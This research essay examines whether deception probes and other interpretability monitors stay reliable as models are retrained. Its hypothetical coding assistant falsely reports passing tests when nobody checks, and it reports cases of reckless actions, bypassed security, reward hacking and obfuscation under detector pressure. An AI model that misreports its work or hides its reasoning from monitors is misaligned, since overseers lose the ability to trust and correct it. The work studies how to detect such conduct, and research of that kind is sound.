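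Transfer also depended on how capable the target model was. A probe trained on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model predicted the right answers to exam questions with an AUC of 0.948 when applied to a 70-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.960 for a probe trained on the larger model itself. Transfer from the larger model to the smaller one was close to chance. This is encouraging for developers, who usually move to more capable models.

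None of these tests involved deception, and deception probes can fail even when the model hasn't changed. *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes* trained probes on three datasets in each of five models. Their mean AUC was 0.88 to 0.91 on the dataset they were trained on but 0.468 on the others. Eleven of the 30 transfers scored below 0.5, and those eleven must have averaged 0.41 or less to bring the mean so low. Some probes therefore tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Such a probe would keep this flaw even if it were translated perfectly to a new model.

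### Why deception might preserve its own signal

The best reason to expect a deception signal in future models is that deception requires it. To deceive strategically, a model has to represent both the truth it is hiding and what its audience will believe. Training that rewards successful deception therefore also maintains these representations. MacDiarmid and colleagues give a version of this argument when they suggest that it may be very hard for a deceptive model to avoid "thinking" about deception.

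Suppose a coding assistant admits failed tests only when someone will check. Let F be 1 if the tests failed and C be 1 if someone will check, with each 0 otherwise.

| F | C | The assistant's report | F + C | F − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | "Passed" (true) | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | "Passed" (true) | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | "Passed" (false) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | "Failed" (true) | 2 | 0 |

The assistant needs information about both F and C to behave this way. If random weight changes damaged either, it would admit failures it could have hidden or tell lies that a reviewer would catch. Either mistake would lower its reward, so the gradient would tend to repair the damage. This protects the signal from decay through disuse, but not from drift, which can move the representations of F and C while later layers adapt.

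Two observations fit the argument. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* reports that asking the sleeper agent whether it was doing something dangerous detected insecure code no better than chance. The probe still worked, so the signal was present even though the model's answers did not reveal it. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions to achieve a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. However, neither shows that the behaviour depended on the signal.

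The argument fails if the behaviour becomes a habit. An assistant that always reports "passed" needs neither F nor C. This habit is easier to catch by other means, because the assistant also lies when someone checks. It is more dangerous in a narrow job where nobody ever checks, because it then works as well as the strategy. A habit doesn't always erase the signal quickly, though. Bottman and Oblomkov's models learned to bluff on nearly every puzzle, yet after up to 200 training steps the original probe could still rank the puzzles accurately.

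The signal may also survive somewhere the probe doesn't read. In the table, the assistant can decide what to report by checking whether F + C is above 1.5. A layer that has added the two may keep only the sum, which is 1 both for the lie and for an honest "passed" under review. No probe at that layer could then tell them apart, though one at an earlier layer could. A reasoning model could also write down that the tests failed and that nobody will check. A probe on the prompt's last token would then read the model's activations too early, and the written reasoning would be the better place to look, unless training had made it less revealing.

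Finally, the assistant never has to compute the category "lie". It needs to know whether the tests failed (F) and whether anyone will check (C), and it lies when F − C is above 0.5. If one layer encodes both F and C linearly, a probe trained on labelled lies can still calculate F − C. But that probe detects failed tests that nobody will check, and would not recognise a lie about a product's battery life. A probe can therefore detect deception reliably in one setting even if the model has no general representation of deception.

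By this argument, the most secure properties are those that a model's outputs depend on across many tasks. Recognition of harmful requests is fairly secure in a model that must refuse them, as are facts the model needs for its answers. Awareness of being tested is secure only if the model behaves differently in tests. Deceptive intent as a general category is among the least secure, because a model can deceive using only particular facts. Secure properties can still drift, and even a property that drifts easily may survive. In Duan's study, for example, personal information moved furthest from its probes, but realignment recovered it.

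### What each safeguard leaves exposed

No single safeguard covers every cause.

| Safeguard | What it helps with | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Rechecking after each weight update | Drift, shifted scores and erasure that the test examples reveal | Kinds of behaviour missing from the test examples |
| Realignment | Drift | Erasure, flaws in the old probe and new forms of the behaviour |
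| Anchoring to earlier weights | Slow loss of unused signals | Changes that the new task strongly rewards; it can also slow learning |
| Readers trained together with the model | Erasure of chosen properties | Properties without good labels, and signals the model doesn't use |
| Keeping probes out of the reward | Obfuscation through direct detector pressure | Drift, erasure and indirect selection |

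Anchoring doesn't help with a model trained from scratch, because there are no earlier weights to anchor it to. Dingeto found that the benefit of a co-trained reader can fade once developers remove the reader.

Rechecking the probe on each new model is the most general safeguard, but for deception it requires known examples of deception by that model. Old transcripts show only whether the new model's activations distinguish honest from deceptive text that another model wrote. Telling the new model to lie produces examples quickly, but the probe may detect the instruction rather than the lie. Researchers can train a copy of the model to deceive, but that changes its weights and may create an unusually prominent signal, as in the sleeper agents. Checking the model's claims against logs provides more natural examples, but only of lies that the logs can contradict. Using the probe to search for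 examples is circular, because it finds only lies that the probe already detects.

Small samples also leave much uncertainty. If a probe catches all n known lies, we can be 95% confident only that its miss rate is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This limit is 26% with ten lies and 3% with 100. If a model deceives once in 10,000 answers, collecting 100 natural examples would require checking about a million answers by some method other than the probe. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of lie that method could detect.

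### How developers use and maintain probes

Misuse detection is an easier problem, and probes for it are already in use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks in user prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This work informed the probes Google DeepMind has deployed in public versions of Gemini.

The probes cost very little to run because they reuse activations that Gemini already computes. A cascade allows a prompt if the probe's score is at most a lower threshold, τ₁, flags it if the score is at least an upper threshold, τ₂, and passes anything in between to a language model. One cascade made fewer errors than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

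Long prompts caused the most trouble. Suppose 100 tokens of harmful text, each scoring 2, appear in a prompt whose other 9,900 tokens each score −1. The average score is −0.97, so a probe that averages over tokens misses the attack. Kramár and colleagues therefore built probes that use the highest score of any token or short window of tokens. These probes handled long prompts better, but the team's methods did little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

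Their main tests vary what users send, not the model's weights. Still, this kind of probe should be relatively easy to maintain when the model changes, because a request for malware is the same request whichever model receives it. Developers can run the same labelled prompts through each new version and refit the probe. There is no such fixed test set for lies by the model itself.

Anthropic's published uses of interpretability are closer to auditing. In tests described in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being evaluated and examined its behaviour. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the company also used natural-language autoencoders when it audited this model before release. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations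 of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents the method, which needs no labelled lies. That makes it attractive for a new model, but Dingeto's results suggest that a good reconstruction of the activations doesn't guarantee a true explanation.

Anthropic also monitored the training of Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to a limited group in April 2026. Two online summaries of the system card, *White-Box Interpretability* and *Section 4b*, describe an automated process that sampled transcripts during post-training. It used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many features, to look for features linked to deception, reward hacking and awareness of being tested. It flagged transcripts in which a feature's activity reached the 99th percentile, and found cases of manipulation and bypassed security. If developers recompute this cutoff for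 each new model, the monitor will still flag transcripts after a uniform shift in scores. But the share flagged then stays at about 1% per feature, so it can't show whether misbehaviour is becoming more common.

Anthropic wrote in its April 2026 risk update for Mythos Preview that it does not train against monitors that read activations or chain of thought, with two exceptions. Filters with access to chains of thought had screened some fine-tuning data from earlier models, and a technical error had let reward code read the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Both exceptions involve written reasoning rather than probes, but the error shows that a monitor can enter training by accident despite a policy against it.

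The company sometimes changes training in response to what its monitors find. To limit overfitting, it recreates the problem in a separate test, develops a fix against that test, and draws the training data from a third source. It does not repeatedly adjust the fix against the original monitors.

Without such separation, selection can act as indirect detector pressure. A developer might try ten training recipes and keep the one with the lowest average probe score. If the differences in score come equally from real behaviour and from the probe's errors, and both follow bell curves, the chosen recipe will score about 1.5 standard deviations below average. About half of that apparent improvement will be error, even though no gradient or reward included the probe.

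### Should developers train on interpretability signals?

Some researchers want to use these signals in training on purpose. Goodfire argues in *Intentional design* (2026) that interpretability can show what a model would learn from a piece of data, so developers can intervene before it learns the wrong thing. *Don't Fight Backprop*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode with two of Goodfire's leaders, describes a first demonstration in which a probe for hallucinations, or invented facts, steered the model while it wrote and supplied a reward for further training.

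The opposing case is that any detector becomes less reliable under optimisation. *Goodfire and training on interpretability* gives the standard warning that penalising bad thoughts leads to obfuscation. The post adds that Goodfire's approach seems different because it splits the gradient into meaningful components and chooses which to apply. The post leaves open whether this avoids obfuscation.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defends research on such methods in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). Some goals, such as acting well for the right reasons rather than because someone is watching, may be easier to specify through a model's internals than through its outputs. All training optimises some imperfect proxy, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason to allow this for behaviour but forbid it for activations. A signal may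 also survive if the model can satisfy the objective in an easier way than by hiding from the detector. Nanda does not know whether using the methods on frontier models would be a net benefit.

*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* goes further and argues that alignment will probably need this kind of training. Finding a direction that tracks reward hacking is hard, but editing a network's goals directly is much harder, so developers who want to change its internals will have to rely on gradients.

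Critics in the discussion of Nanda's post reply that developers need a detector they haven't trained against. After training on behaviour, they can still check the chain of thought, and after training on that, they can check the activations. If they train on activations and the bad signal disappears, they may have no way left to tell whether the problem is gone or only better hidden. One critic also expects companies to adopt any useful method unless someone has already shown that it causes obfuscation. Nanda answers that "internals" covers many tools, so nonlinear probes or other methods might still work if linear probes failed. Nanda also doubts that interpretability is reliable enough yet to serve as the final test.

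Nanda and a commenter disagree about how soon this will matter. Nanda thinks frontier companies' training systems would be difficult to adapt, so the companies would need a large benefit to bother. The commenter estimates that adding a probe's score to the reward would take a few days at most.

*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* agrees with critics about the straightforward version of this training for language models but supports research on other designs. Its example is the human brain, where believing that a distant friend is suffering can trigger an innate reward signal. In effect, the reward system reads part of the brain's learned model of the world.

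The experiments described earlier partly support both cases. Training against a frozen probe quickly made that probe unreliable, as the critics predict, but fresh probes still recovered most of the signal. Nanda worries more about probes that developers keep refitting, because training against them could eventually make the property unreadable to any probe. The language-model runs showed no such loss, but Fel and colleagues' runs lasted only a few hundred steps. In their image classifier, a penalty that followed the signal as it moved did appear to erase it at the last layer.

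Developers who use a probe in training can no longer treat its score as independent evidence that the training succeeded. They need other detectors that played no part in training, and labelled examples to check that those detectors still work. Keeping every probe out of training would remove the direct pressure on the model to evade them, but developers would still need to check the probes against labelled examples, because ordinary training can disable them too.
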